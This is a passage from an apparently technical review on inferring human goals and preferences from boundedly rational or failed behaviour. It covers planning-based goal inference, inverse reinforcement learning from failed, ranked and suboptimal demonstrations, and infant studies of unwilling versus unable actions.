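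In *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook soup together, Laidlaw and Dragan found that their model predicted real players far better than softmax choice did, and about as well as a model trained on much more data from human players. But they gave their model the players' goal, so they did not test whether it infers goals better. Their model also doesn't explain why someone settles on a bad route. Explaining that would require a description of how people plan.

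### Planning a few steps at a time

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who plans part of the way, acts, and then plans again. The main example is a maze with three coloured gems, where some gems are behind locked doors and each key can be used only once.

The person searches for a route by imagining positions in the maze. They tend to explore from positions with a low total of steps so far plus estimated steps remaining, but the estimate ignores doors. A random budget limits how many positions they consider. In most of the tests, the budget averages about 38 positions, and very small or very large budgets are rare. When the budget runs out, the person walks to the last position they considered and searches again from there. They also search again if something unexpected happens.

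To infer the goal, the observer has to run this process backwards. Considering every possible plan would take far too long, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use a *particle filter*, which keeps a limited number of guesses, or particles, and updates them as the person moves. Each particle consists of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the method *sequential inverse plan search* (SIPS).

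The program first draws goals from the observer's prior, using ten particles for each possible goal in the main tests. Each particle contains an imagined person with a goal and a plan. At every step, the program moves that person one step along the plan, and extends the plan with a new random search only if it has run out. It then multiplies the particle's weight by the probability, under that particle, of what the observer saw. If the imagined person turned left when the real one turned right, the particle loses most of its weight. When a few particles hold nearly all the weight, the program copies those and drops the rest. It can also give some particles a new goal, or a new plan from the point where the old one went wrong, in case it discarded the right answer too early. The probability of a goal is the share of the total weight held by particles with that goal.

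In one example, a person wants the blue gem, which is behind two doors. They pick up a key, walk past the door to the red gem and unlock the first door on the way to the blue one. Because they didn't fetch two more keys first, they can no longer reach the blue gem. When the person picks up the key, all three gems remain possible goals under SIPS. It rules out the red gem when they pass its door, and infers that they want the blue gem when they unlock the door, even though doing so makes that gem unreachable.

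Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose the yellow gem needs no key, and blue and yellow start at even odds. Someone who wants the blue gem and plans only a little way ahead might unlock that door 40 per cent of the time, because it brings them closer. Someone who wants the yellow gem has no reason to, and might do it 2 per cent of the time. Unlocking the door therefore raises the probability of blue to 0.95. If the observer instead assumes complete planning with random slips, someone who wants the blue gem would know that unlocking the door loses the gem for ever, and might do it 0.1 per cent of the time. With the yellow rate still at 2 per cent, unlocking the door then lowers the probability of blue to 0.05.

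Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with a method that assumes softmax choice and tries to work out the whole task in advance. The table shows how often each method ranked the right goal first after three quarters of the person's actions. The last column is for a version of the second method that was given those actions before it started planning.

| Task | Possible goals | SIPS | Softmax | Softmax, actions seen in advance |
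|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi delivery | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The low scores in the fourth column mostly reflect calculations too large to finish. When given an unfair advantage, the softmax observer beat SIPS on all four tasks. These figures therefore show that SIPS makes inference practical to compute, not that it models people more accurately. The people in these tests were also simulated, and SIPS's own model of planning generated the imperfect ones. With five real people, SIPS ranked the right goal first 79 per cent of the time in the gem maze and 73 per cent in the spelling task.

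The comparison with human judges favours SIPS more clearly. Eight people watched ten paths through the gem maze, six of them flawed, and judged the goal as each path unfolded. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and 0.51 with those of the softmax observer.

SIPS chooses from a fixed list of goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) extends a later version of the model to open-ended goals. For example, the extended model can propose the word "pink" as the goal after someone puts the letter i on the letter n. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) writes a robot's possible goals as short computer programs and tests each one against a planner with limits on both the order of its subtasks and the exact movements.

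### Slips, misspellings and short plans

A person who turns back for their keys one step out of the house may have made a careless movement, while one who turns back at the bus stop probably forgot to plan for the keys. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds such distinctions to the replanning model by allowing the agent to plan too little, carry out an unintended action, or briefly confuse the goal with something similar.

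In their first experiment, 18 people watched 16 paths through the gem maze. In one path, the person in the maze used up a key and could no longer reach the red gem. The participants recognised red as the goal as soon as the door opened, although they knew that the person would now fail. The replanning model made the same inference. Under softmax choice, the probability of red fell at that moment and that of yellow rose, because yellow was the only gem left that needed no keys.

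In the other experiment, 27 people watched someone stack lettered blocks into one of five words. When the blocks spelled "paer", most people inferred that the goal was "pear". The softmax observer assigned a higher probability to "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from there.

The full model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks, higher than for softmax choice or any version with one kind of mistake removed. But simpler models did slightly better on careless movements in the maze, and softmax choice did well on short-sighted stacking, probably because the builder had to undo only one or two moves, and a planning failure that short looks just like a slip.

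People didn't need to identify the mistake to infer the goal. When Alanqary and colleagues asked about the last two sequences, 81 per cent of participants in the maze experiment and 70 per cent in the blocks experiment noticed a mistake where there was one. But participants correctly identified careless movements only 20 per cent of the time.

### How much thinking someone did

Under softmax choice, the chance of an error depends on what the options are worth, not on how hard it is to find the best one. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes a person in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find. When the route to the orange star is harder to work out, though no longer, the person goes to the blue star. A limit on how far ahead the person can search explains both choices, but a fixed preference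 between the stars does not. A helper who knew about this limit would suggest the first turn towards the orange star.

Jacob and colleagues infer a distribution of *budgets*, or amounts of computation, for each person or group, together with a shared reward R:

P(a | s) = Σ_b P(b | person) × π(a | s; R, b)

The last factor is the probability of the action if the person stops thinking after b steps. Many planning methods improve an answer step by step, so running one up to the largest budget also gives the answer for every smaller budget. Computing the whole sum therefore takes little more computation than computing its last term.

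In a maze with five exits, the budget was the number of moves a simulated person looked ahead. The method recovered budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 almost perfectly and predicted 44 per cent of moves. Softmax choice predicted 20 per cent and gave all five people about the same α. Jacob and colleagues think the remaining errors came from the inferred values of the exits. The method was therefore better at recovering ability than preferences, even though the simulated people planned exactly as it assumed.

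They also studied two games with real players. In a colour-naming game with 46,994 rounds, a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out. The budget is the number of steps of reasoning about how the other player will understand the words. The inferred budgets suggested that the least successful pairs used words literally and that better pairs sometimes reasoned about the listener. In chess, the budget is the number of positions examined, and the inferred budget rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed.

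We would expect these patterns if the budgets measure thinking, but using the budgets hardly improved predictions. In chess, accuracy was 44.2 per cent with budgets inferred by player rating and 43.8 per cent for the best rival method. In the colour game, the budget method did slightly better than its rival when the researchers grouped players by skill, and slightly worse when they grouped rounds by difficulty. Players of both games clearly want to win, so neither game was a test of whether the method can separate limited thinking from an unusual goal.

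Planning skill is also different from the physical skill needed to carry out a plan. A darts player may choose a poor target, or choose a good one and miss it. *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains* (2024) explains that an early method estimated physical skill from the rewards a player earned, which fails for players who choose their targets badly. A later method, JEEDS, estimates both skills at once, using the player's actions as evidence of physical skill and the rewards as evidence of how well the player decides.

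### What people leave out of the picture

Even someone who plans well may plan with a simplified picture of the task, which psychologists call a *construal*. A driver who wants to overtake needs to think about the car in front and the one in the next lane, but not about a car parked at the roadside. One theory, *value-guided construal*, treats this as a trade-off:

value of a construal = value of the plan it leads to − number of things in it

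Suppose that overtaking safely is worth 100. A mental picture with all three cars is worth 97, and one without the parked car is worth 98. Leaving out the car in the next lane as well risks a crash, so that picture might be worth only 59. In maze experiments, *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021) found that this trade-off between planning well and keeping the picture simple predicted which obstacles people were aware of and could later recall.

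A construal can contain the same errors as a false belief about what actions do. But these errors come from leaving things out to save effort, so the theory predicts which things a person is likely to miss.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, studied what happens when the observer ignores construals. They imagine a woman who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she doesn't notice the building is open, she eats at the restaurant, and an observer who assumes she noticed will wrongly infer that she prefers the restaurant.

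Their experiment used three small grids with a pink goal, a yellow goal and square blocks. Some blocks had pale notches that people could walk through, but a person who paid no attention to them would treat every block as solid. Only one grid had a route to the pink goal that did not go through a notch. Someone who preferred pink and ignored the notches therefore went to pink once and to yellow twice.

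Suppose a person picks the wrong goal 5 per cent of the time when both seem reachable, and the observer starts with even odds on the preference and on whether the person notices notches. Under each of the four explanations, these three walks have the following probabilities.

| Explanation | Likelihood of the three walks |
|---|---|
| Prefers pink, notices notches | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002 |
| Prefers pink, ignores notches | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.95 |
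| Prefers yellow, notices notches | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 |
| Prefers yellow, ignores notches | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.05 |

An observer who considers all four rows puts the probability that the person prefers pink at 0.91. An observer who assumes that everybody notices the notches considers only two of the rows, and puts the probability that the person prefers yellow at 0.95. The results from Rane and colleagues' two programs differed in the same way.

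They then showed the walks to 100 people. When the walker preferred pink and ignored the notches, 70 per cent of participants correctly inferred the preference, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the three easier cases. People's judgements correlated at 0.97 with the program that considered construals and at 0.76 with the one that did not, but each figure is based on only four cases. The instructions had told participants that walkers might not be paying attention to the notches, and that a goal might then seem out of reach. The study therefore shows that people can use this explanation when they have been told about it, but not how often they would think of it themselves.

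### Recent work on attention and foresight

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, tested whether preferences can always explain behaviour caused by inattention. They simulated a driver who tended to overlook ice, on which the car slipped sideways 40 per cent of the time. They fitted a model of a driver who sees everything but may enjoy driving on ice, with adjustable noise and patience. The inattentive driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted driver drove more erratically, mostly avoided the second patch and sometimes missed the destination.

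This makes sense because a driver who likes ice still plans for a skid, while one who hasn't noticed the ice does not. However, the researchers allowed only two bonuses, one for ice in general and one for ice between traffic cones. An observer able to assign a separate reward to every action in every place could fit the behaviour much more closely.

When the observer knew the rewards, the method could recover drivers' attention biases from their routes. It worked well for ice and cones but less well for parked cars, because hitting one is penalised so heavily that even drivers inclined to ignore them usually attend to them. In a more realistic simulator, 12 minutes of driving per driver was enough to recover the biases. All the drivers were simulated. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring rewards and attention together to future work.

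In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) inferred rewards from the behaviour of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. Their method trains several planners that share one reward but plan different distances ahead. It then learns which planners best describe people in each situation. The table shows how often each method's most likely action matched the person's.

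| Method | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth varies between attempts | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth varies from moment to moment | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying behaviour, with no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Planners that pursue a reward predicted better when their foresight could vary, although copying still predicted best. Varying foresight seems to have changed the inferred wants much less than the predictions. The rewards inferred this way correlated at about 0.75 and 0.86 with those from the method that assumes unlimited foresight, not far below the agreement between two runs of Kim and colleagues' own method (0.80 and 0.87).

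Kim and colleagues compared the inferred planning depth with questionnaires, but nobody measured how far ahead participants actually looked. On the highway, people who described themselves as more impulsive showed a larger change in inferred depth when a car was close (a correlation of 0.42 after adjusting for their scores in the game). But this measure of change reproduced poorly between training runs. The researchers suggest testing the method by putting people under time pressure, which should make them look less far ahead without changing what they want.

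### Not thinking of it and not caring

Suppose someone always buys the cheapest eggs. They may never have read the label about how the hens live, or they may have read it and not cared. If they never read labels, how much they would care about the hens doesn't affect what they buy, so observing more shopping trips won't reveal it.

Occasional attention is nearly as hard to recognise. If two boxes differ only in their labels and shoppers have an α of 1, someone who always reads the label and values better conditions for the hens at 0.5 picks the better box 62 per cent of the time. So does someone who reads it half the time and values better conditions at 1.07. Changing the price barely helps to distinguish them. If the better box costs 3 more, in the same units, the first shopper buys it 8 per cent of the time and the second 9 per cent.

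Observers succeeded in cases that gave them evidence the egg purchase lacks. The walker who ignored the notches went to the pink goal in the one grid where it seemed reachable. Attention made no difference there, so the choice showed what the walker wanted. Without that grid, the walks would have revealed nothing about the walker's preference, even to an observer who knew the walker ignored notches. The person in Jacob and colleagues' maze likewise chose the orange star when it was easy to find. The driver's inattention was visible because ice affects where the car goes, which the driver cared about anyway. The hens' living conditions don't affect anything else the shopper wants, so overlooking them has no consequences that an observer could see.

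Value-guided construal suggests a way around this. If people leave out only what isn't worth the effort of considering, then not thinking of something is evidence of not caring much about it. This is plausible for a shopper who knows what the labels say and has stopped reading them. It fails for someone who doesn't know that an option exists, because they can't have judged it unimportant. Rane and colleagues mention people who don't apply for financial support because they have never heard of it. They look the same as people who don't want the support until somebody tells them about it or asks whether they want it.

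## Learning goals from failed and unskilled demonstrations

Someone throws a ball twice at a wall covered in coloured stripes. The first throw hits 1.6 metres up and the second 2.4 metres up. An observer who assumes that people get what they want must conclude that the person aimed for one height and then the other. If the observer knows that both throws missed, they can rule out both heights and might guess that the target is between them.

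Robots that learn by watching people often face this problem, because owners may want a robot to do things they do badly themselves. Researchers call each recorded attempt a *demonstration*. Most methods for learning from poor demonstrations rely on extra information rather than a model of how the person plans. This information could be, for example, a label marking an attempt as a failure, a ranking of the attempts, or an estimate of each person's skill.

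### Aiming between the misses

Grollman and Billard (2011), in *Donut as I do*, designed a robot that avoids repeating people's mistakes. In a workshop paper of the same year, *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, they assume that the person is trying to do the task and tries to correct each failure. Where several failed attempts are similar in part of a movement, the robot treats that part as probably correct. Where they differ, it treats them all as probably wrong and explores the range they cover. The idea came partly from infants' ability to copy what an adult meant to do after seeing only failed attempts.

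The robot first fits bell curves to the velocities that people chose at each position. If the attempts had succeeded, it could use the average velocity, but after failures the average may be wrong too. Grollman and Billard (2012), in *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, therefore subtract a narrow bell curve from a wider one with the same centre:

D(x) = 2N(x; μ, Σ/r²) − N(x; μ, Σ/q²), with r < q

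Here x is a velocity, N is a bell curve, and μ and Σ are the average and variance of the attempts. The resulting curve has a dip in the middle, like a slice through a donut. The robot chooses r and q to make the dip deep and the peaks far apart where the attempts vary a lot. If the attempts agree, the curve stays close to an ordinary bell curve and the robot copies what people did.

They tested this on a robot arm with two tasks: flipping a foam block so that it stood on end, and launching a ball into a basket with a catapult. The robot saw two failed attempts at each task and got no score for its own tries. It needed 4.2 tries on average to flip the block and 6.7 to hit the basket. People learning the same tasks needed 5.2 and 3.5 tries, respectively.

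The method did less well when there were more variables to adjust. In simulated minigolf and a related abstract task, people chose values for up to four variables, such as the speed and angle of a shot. The best strategy overall was to search near the person's last attempt. In one hard task with a single right answer, that strategy took 335 tries after one person's failures, while a version that avoided every known failure took 6,547. After another person's failures, searching near the last attempt took 198 tries and avoiding every known failure took 59. Grollman and Billard concluded that people are good guides because they get much richer feedback than the robot does. Rai, de Chambrier and Billard (2013), in *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems*, later found that failed human attempts at ping-pong helped a robot learn faster than a random strategy.

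Learning from what failed attempts have in common works only if people's errors vary. A pilot who underestimates gravity may fire the engine too late every time. The robot would then copy the late firing, the one part of the landing that was wrong, because all the attempts share it.

### Moving away from failures

Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, combine failed demonstrations with successful ones. They write the reward as a weighted sum of *features*, such as reaching a target or standing right next to a person. For each feature k, μ_k is the amount a policy collects on average during a trip. The robot should match the successes on every feature while differing from the failures:

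maximise H(π) + Σ_k θ_k z_k − (λ/2) Σ_k θ_k²

subject to μ_k(π) = μ_k(successes) and μ_k(π) − μ_k(failures) = z_k for every k

H(π) measures how random the policy's choices are. Maximising it keeps the program from inferring preferences that the demonstrations don't support, and leads to softmax choice. The variable z_k is the difference between the policy and the failed demonstrations on feature k, θ_k is the weight on that difference, and λ is a constant that keeps the θ values small.

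In the solution, each feature's weight in the reward has two parts. The program learns the part that comes from the successes in small steps, as in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The part that comes from the failures has an exact formula:

w_k = (μ_k(π) − μ_k(failures)) / λ

Suppose the failed trips spent 8 steps right next to a person, and the robot's current policy spends 2. If λ is 10, being next to a person gets an extra weight of −0.6, and the next policy will keep further away.

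The robot's behaviour can swing back and forth because one part changes gradually while the other jumps straight to its solution. Shiarlis and colleagues reduce this by *annealing* λ. They start it high, so that the failures hardly count, and the program multiplies it by a constant below 1 in every round until it reaches a set minimum.

A failed attempt may be right in most respects. For example, a delivery robot might take the best route to the right office but bump into someone on the way. A learner that did the opposite of everything in that attempt would go to the wrong office. The formula limits this risk because, as the policy comes to match the successes, it also matches the failures on every feature the two share. The weights from the failures then shrink for those features and stay large only where successes and failures differ.

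Shiarlis and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a robot had to reach a target while avoiding a moving obstacle. In one version, the failed demonstrations showed the robot only seeking out the obstacle. In another, they showed it also reaching the target. In a third, the successful demonstrations never showed how to avoid the obstacle. The method earned more of the true reward than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning in all three. In the first version, it still did better as the number of starting positions for successful demonstrations rose from 5 to 2,000, while failed ones started from only 5. It also did better in a simulated factory with 512 states.

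They then used recordings of 47 trips in which an expert steered a real robot politely past people, and of 59 simulated trips that deliberately broke social rules. Nobody knew the true reward, so they inferred one from each set and treated those as the truth. This makes the test weaker than the use of a real robot suggests.

In all these experiments, the failures came from a person or program pursuing a bad goal. Someone who tries to pass politely and misjudges the distance behaves differently from someone who wants a collision. When people pursue the right goal and narrowly miss, averaging can hide the failure. The two throws at the wall hit it at an average height of 2 metres. If the target is also at 2 metres and height is the only feature, the failures look the same as successes, and the robot learns nothing from them.

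*Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Xie, Li and Zhang, uses failures as constraints on the reward. Each constraint splits the possible rewards along a flat boundary and keeps the rewards on one side.

### Who decides that an attempt failed?

All these methods need someone to say which attempts failed, and that person must know something about the goal. Grollman and Billard's robot kept trying until a person saw it succeed and stopped it. According to Brown, Goo and colleagues, who worked on a later method, someone also had to sort the original failed demonstrations by hand into overshoots and undershoots.

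A failure label is more informative when there are fewer possible goals. The drinks machine offers only two drinks, so an observer who learns that a left press failed knows that the person wanted coffee. The observer still can't tell from the label whether the person had the buttons mixed up or slipped. For the throws at the wall, each label rules out one height and leaves many others possible.

Shiarlis and colleagues reply that labelling a demonstration as a failure can be easy even when describing the goal is hard. Nobody can write down a complete reward function for driving, but most people can tell whether a drive went badly. This is a good argument for tasks where everyone agrees on what counts as success, but not for the smoker, because people can disagree about whether smoking a cigarette is a failure.

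### Ranking the attempts

When every attempt is mediocre, a label of success or failure is too crude. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used rankings instead. Their method, T-REX, trains a neural network to assign a reward to each moment of an attempt, so that better attempts have higher totals. If attempt j ranks above attempt i, training raises

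P(j beats i) = exp(R_j) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j))

where R_i and R_j are the total rewards of the two attempts, as in softmax choice between two options.

T-REX learns a reward that increases as the ranked attempts get better, rather than treating the demonstrations as nearly ideal. A program can then pursue that reward further than any demonstrator did. The ranking also rules out a reward of zero for everything, which would otherwise fit any behaviour.

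Brown and colleagues tested this on eight Atari video games. For each game, they used 12 demonstrations from a program at different stages of training, ranked by their true scores. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games. In *Breakout*, for example, it scored 221 points against 32. In the eighth game, *Hero*, it scored zero, while the best demonstration scored 13,235.

T-REX sometimes scored highly without inferring the right goal. In *Q\*bert*, the inferred reward matched the real score poorly, but the program scored 32,346 points, compared with 800 for the best demonstration, by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge. In *Pong*, the network assigned higher reward to long, close games.

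The rankings did not have to be perfect. When online workers compared the demonstrations, they agreed with the true scores on 63 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. For simulated walking robots, Brown and colleagues also tried ranking attempts by when they were made, with later ones ranked higher. This usually worked about as well as the true ranking, but it assumes that the demonstrator improves over time, so it would misorder the attempts of someone who gets tired and careless.

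### Estimating each person's expertise

If nobody can label or rank the attempts, an observer can still compare the people who made them. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) assume that everyone shares one true reward r, but that person i acts as if it were r + ε_i, where ε_i is that person's small bias. Each person chooses actions by the softmax rule with their own noise parameter β_i.

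The program estimates the shared reward r and everyone's ε_i and β_i together, by looking for the values that make the demonstrations most likely. People with a higher β_i have more influence on the estimate of r. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that treating everyone as one expert gives a policy that performs only as well as the average demonstrator.

Their own method is not guaranteed to find the true reward, because other answers fit equally well. At one extreme, the shared reward is zero and each person's behaviour comes entirely from their own bias. To avoid this, the method penalises large biases. Suppose three people with the same β act as if tea were better than coffee by 1, 2 and 3. Any shared value fits all three if their biases make up the difference, but penalising the squares of the biases favours 2, the average. If all three had read the same misleading advertisement for tea, the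 average would include the advertisement's effect. The method can remove errors that differ between people, but not errors they share. It would also treat someone who really prefers coffee as biased.

In a simulated grid with five demonstrators, Beliaev and Pedarsani's method improved on ordinary inverse reinforcement learning by 30.3 per cent on average. In *Lunar Lander*, with three simulated pilots who were both noisy and biased, it scored 1.28 times as much as the best pilot, while a version that ignored differences between pilots scored 0.68 times as much. Outside the grid, they measured only how well the learned policies performed, not whether the inferred rewards were right.

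### Keeping every reward that fits

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) keep every reward consistent with limits on how far each person's results could be from the best possible. This lets them avoid modelling people's errors.

They describe a person's behaviour by d(s, a), the share of time the person spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. The rewards r(s, a) are never negative and add up to 1. The average reward the person earns is then r·d = Σ r(s, a)d(s, a), and the *shortfall* is the person's regret, measured on this average:

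SubOpt(r, d) = max_d′ r·d′ − r·d

The observer declares a maximum shortfall ε_k for each person k. The *feasible reward set* contains every reward that keeps everyone within their limit:

R = {r : SubOpt(r, d_k) ≤ ε_k for every k}

Take a single choice between two buttons, with rewards r₁ and r₂ that add up to 1. Someone presses the first button 70 per cent of the time, and the observer declares a shortfall of at most 0.1. If the first button is better, the person loses r₁ − r₂ on the other 30 per cent of presses, so

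0.3(2r₁ − 1) ≤ 0.1, which gives r₁ ≤ 2/3

If the second button is better, the person loses r₂ − r₁ on 70 per cent of presses, so

0.7(1 − 2r₁) ≤ 0.1, which gives r₁ ≥ 3/7

The first reward, r₁, is therefore between 3/7 and 2/3. Since r₁ could be above or below 1/2, the observer can't tell which button the person prefers. An observer who assumed softmax choice with a noise parameter of 1 would infer a single value, r₁ = 0.92, which the declared limit rules out.

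A second person with the same goal might press the first button 95 per cent of the time, with a shortfall of at most 0.02. This raises the lower limit for r₁ from 0.43 to 0.49 and leaves the upper limit at 2/3. The constraints can't exclude r₁ = 1/2, however skilled the demonstrators are, because someone who gets the same reward from both buttons can't fall short.

A comparison can settle the preference. If the observer also knows that the second person earns at least 0.05 more than the first, then 0.25(2r₁ − 1) ≥ 0.05, so r₁ is at least 0.6. Kim and colleagues show how to add such comparisons to the constraints. When there are none, they choose the feasible reward under which the demonstrators most outperform some behaviour known to be poor, such as pressing at random. In the first person's case, this selects r₁ = 2/3. The choice depends on assuming that people do better than chance at getting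 what they want, which excludes the anti-greedy planner.

### When more demonstrators help

Adding a demonstrator can only remove rewards from the feasible set. Kim and colleagues prove that it removes at least one exactly when the new person's declared shortfall is smaller than their largest shortfall under any reward still in the set. If the second button-presser's declared shortfall had been 0.2 instead of 0.02, adding that person would have removed no rewards, because their largest shortfall was 0.14.

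They also give a condition that is easier to check. Suppose the earlier demonstrators used a total of *n* different state-action combinations, and a new demonstrator spends a fraction *a* of their time on other combinations. The set of possible rewards must shrink if the new demonstrator's declared shortfall is below *a*/*n*. The proof uses a reward that assigns 1/*n* to each combination already seen and 0 to the rest. Under this reward, the earlier demonstrators are all perfect, but the new one falls short by *a*/*n*. This is more than the declared shortfall, so the new constraint rules the reward out. With 50 combinations seen and 20 per cent of the new demonstrator's time spent on others, the declared shortfall must be below 0.004. The threshold is this small because the rewards add up to 1.

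Smaller sets are useful only if they approach the right answer. If d* is the ideal behaviour, Kim and colleagues measure the remaining error by its largest shortfall under any reward still in the set. Their first recovery theorem limits this error when someone, or some weighted mix of people, behaves almost ideally:

largest shortfall of d* ≤ min (‖d − d*‖₁ + ε)

The minimum is over all weighted mixes of the demonstrators. For each mix, ε is the sum of their declared shortfalls with the same weights, and ‖d − d*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the mix and the ideal. A person who presses the best button 95 per cent of the time differs from the ideal by 0.1, so with a declared shortfall of 0.05 they give a limit of 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15.

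The second theorem doesn't need anyone to be close to ideal. It requires every bad reward r̃, meaning one under which the ideal behaviour falls short by more than δ, to conflict with at least one demonstrator. To find the conflict, we compare r̃ with some reward r′ under which d* really is ideal:

SubOpt(r̃, d_k) = SubOpt(r̃, d*) + (r̃ − r′)·(d* − d_k) + SubOpt(r′, d_k)

The first term is more than δ. The theorem assumes that the second is positive, meaning that switching from r′ to r̃ benefits the ideal behaviour more than it benefits person k. It also assumes that person k comes within δ of their limit under r′, so the last term is at least ε_k − δ. The total is then more than ε_k, and the constraint rules out r̃. If there is such a demonstrator for every bad reward, the remaining error is at most δ. An observer can't easily check this condition in advance, because it depends on the ideal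 behaviour they are trying to find.

### Outvoted by bad demonstrators

Kim and colleagues prove that two common kinds of estimator can stay badly wrong even when their first theorem guarantees an error close to zero. One kind assumes softmax choice, with a noise parameter for each person based on the declared limit on their shortfall. Suppose one person presses the better button 99 per cent of the time, with a limit of 0.01, and 22 others always press the worse one, with a limit of 1. Even if the estimator gives the first person a noise parameter of 5 and the others only 0.5, it concludes that the worse button is better by more than 0.5, because the 22 people's choices together outweigh the expert's. In the feasible set, the limits of 1 exclude no rewards, and the expert's constraint keeps the better button's reward between 0.495 and 1.

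This proof covers noise parameters that the observer fixes beforehand. Beliaev and Pedarsani's method instead estimates them from behaviour, along with each person's bias, so the proof does not directly apply to it.

The other estimator learns from rankings, as T-REX does. In this example, an expert always presses the best of three buttons, two mediocre people press the second-best 95 per cent of the time and the best 5 per cent, and a fourth person always presses the worst. The observer learns, correctly, that each of the first three people did better than the fourth. Two of those comparisons mainly favour the second-best button and only one favours the best, so the estimator assigns all the reward to the second-best. Adding a comparison between the expert and either mediocre person would be enough to put the best button first.

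In their main experiment, simulated travellers crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that could shorten the journey. In one version, each new traveller knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was ideal. In the other, each traveller knew only one portal, which no other traveller knew. The declared shortfall was 0.1 for every traveller. The table shows how far the ideal behaviour fell short under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 maps.

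| Travellers and method | 1 traveller | 20 travellers |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge, feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing knowledge, softmax choice | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each, feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each, softmax choice | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When each traveller knew only one portal, the feasible set still came close to the right answer, although no traveller had shown the whole route. The softmax method hardly improved, because most travellers did not use any given portal.

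Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model to evaluate solutions to arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. They then tested how often the trained model ranked a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool. With the feasible-set method, it did so 64 per cent of the time after one demonstrator and 75 per cent after five. With the softmax method, it averaged 32 per cent, worse than guessing. The comparison was not quite equal, because only the feasible-set method received an example of poor work, a solution with "unknown" in place of every tool.

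The travellers who missed a portal did not know about it, so they lacked knowledge rather than skill. The method combines both into a single shortfall. It can separate what people want from how well they do, but a helper can't use it to decide whether to give them information or physical help.

### When the declared shortfall is wrong

The theorems assume that the declared shortfalls are large enough to keep the true reward in the set. Suppose the person who presses the first button 70 per cent of the time values it at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. The true shortfall is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The table shows what the observer would infer from different declared values.

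| Declared shortfall | Inferred range for the first reward | Includes the true value, 0.9? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 only | No |
| 0.02 | 0.49 to 0.53 | No |
| 0.1 | 0.43 to 0.67 | No |
| 0.24 | 0.33 to 0.9 | Just |
| 0.3 | 0.29 to 1 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0 to 1 | Yes |

The answer will be vague if the observer declares too large a shortfall, and precise but wrong if the declared shortfall is too small. The more an observer overrates the person's skill, the more indifferent the person seems, because the observer has to explain the presses of the second button as indifference.

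The observer couldn't detect the mistake from the demonstrations alone, because equal rewards satisfy every constraint and so the set of possible rewards never becomes empty. A comparison of earnings could reveal it. If the observer knew that the person who presses the first button 95 per cent of the time earns 0.2 more, r₁ would have to be at least 0.9. But with a declared shortfall of 0.1, r₁ can't be above 0.67. No reward would fit both limits, so the observer would know that one of the assumptions was false.

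People rarely know these limits, because measuring how far someone falls short of the best result requires knowing what counts as a good result. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and gradually lowering them while checking how well the learned behaviour performs. Someone can check a box-stacking robot by watching whether the boxes stay up, but checking the smoker's case would require knowing whether the smoker wants to quit.

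## Observations that separate the explanations

*Unwilling versus unable* describes how infants reacted when an adult held out a toy but didn't give it to them. In some cases she was teasing, and in others she tried to hand the toy over but dropped it. At 9, 12 and 18 months, infants showed more signs of impatience, such as reaching for the toy or looking away, when the adult was unwilling to give it to them than when she was unable to. Six-month-olds showed no sign of telling the two apart. The infants went without the toy either way, so the older ones must have been responding to how the adult behaved.

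As they get older, infants also begin to see a goal in failed actions. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* used *habituation*, in which researchers repeat an event until infants lose interest, then change it and measure how long they look. Infants of 10 and 12 months recognised that both successful and failed reaches were directed at a goal, while 8-month-olds recognised this only for successful reaches.

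### Completing someone else's action

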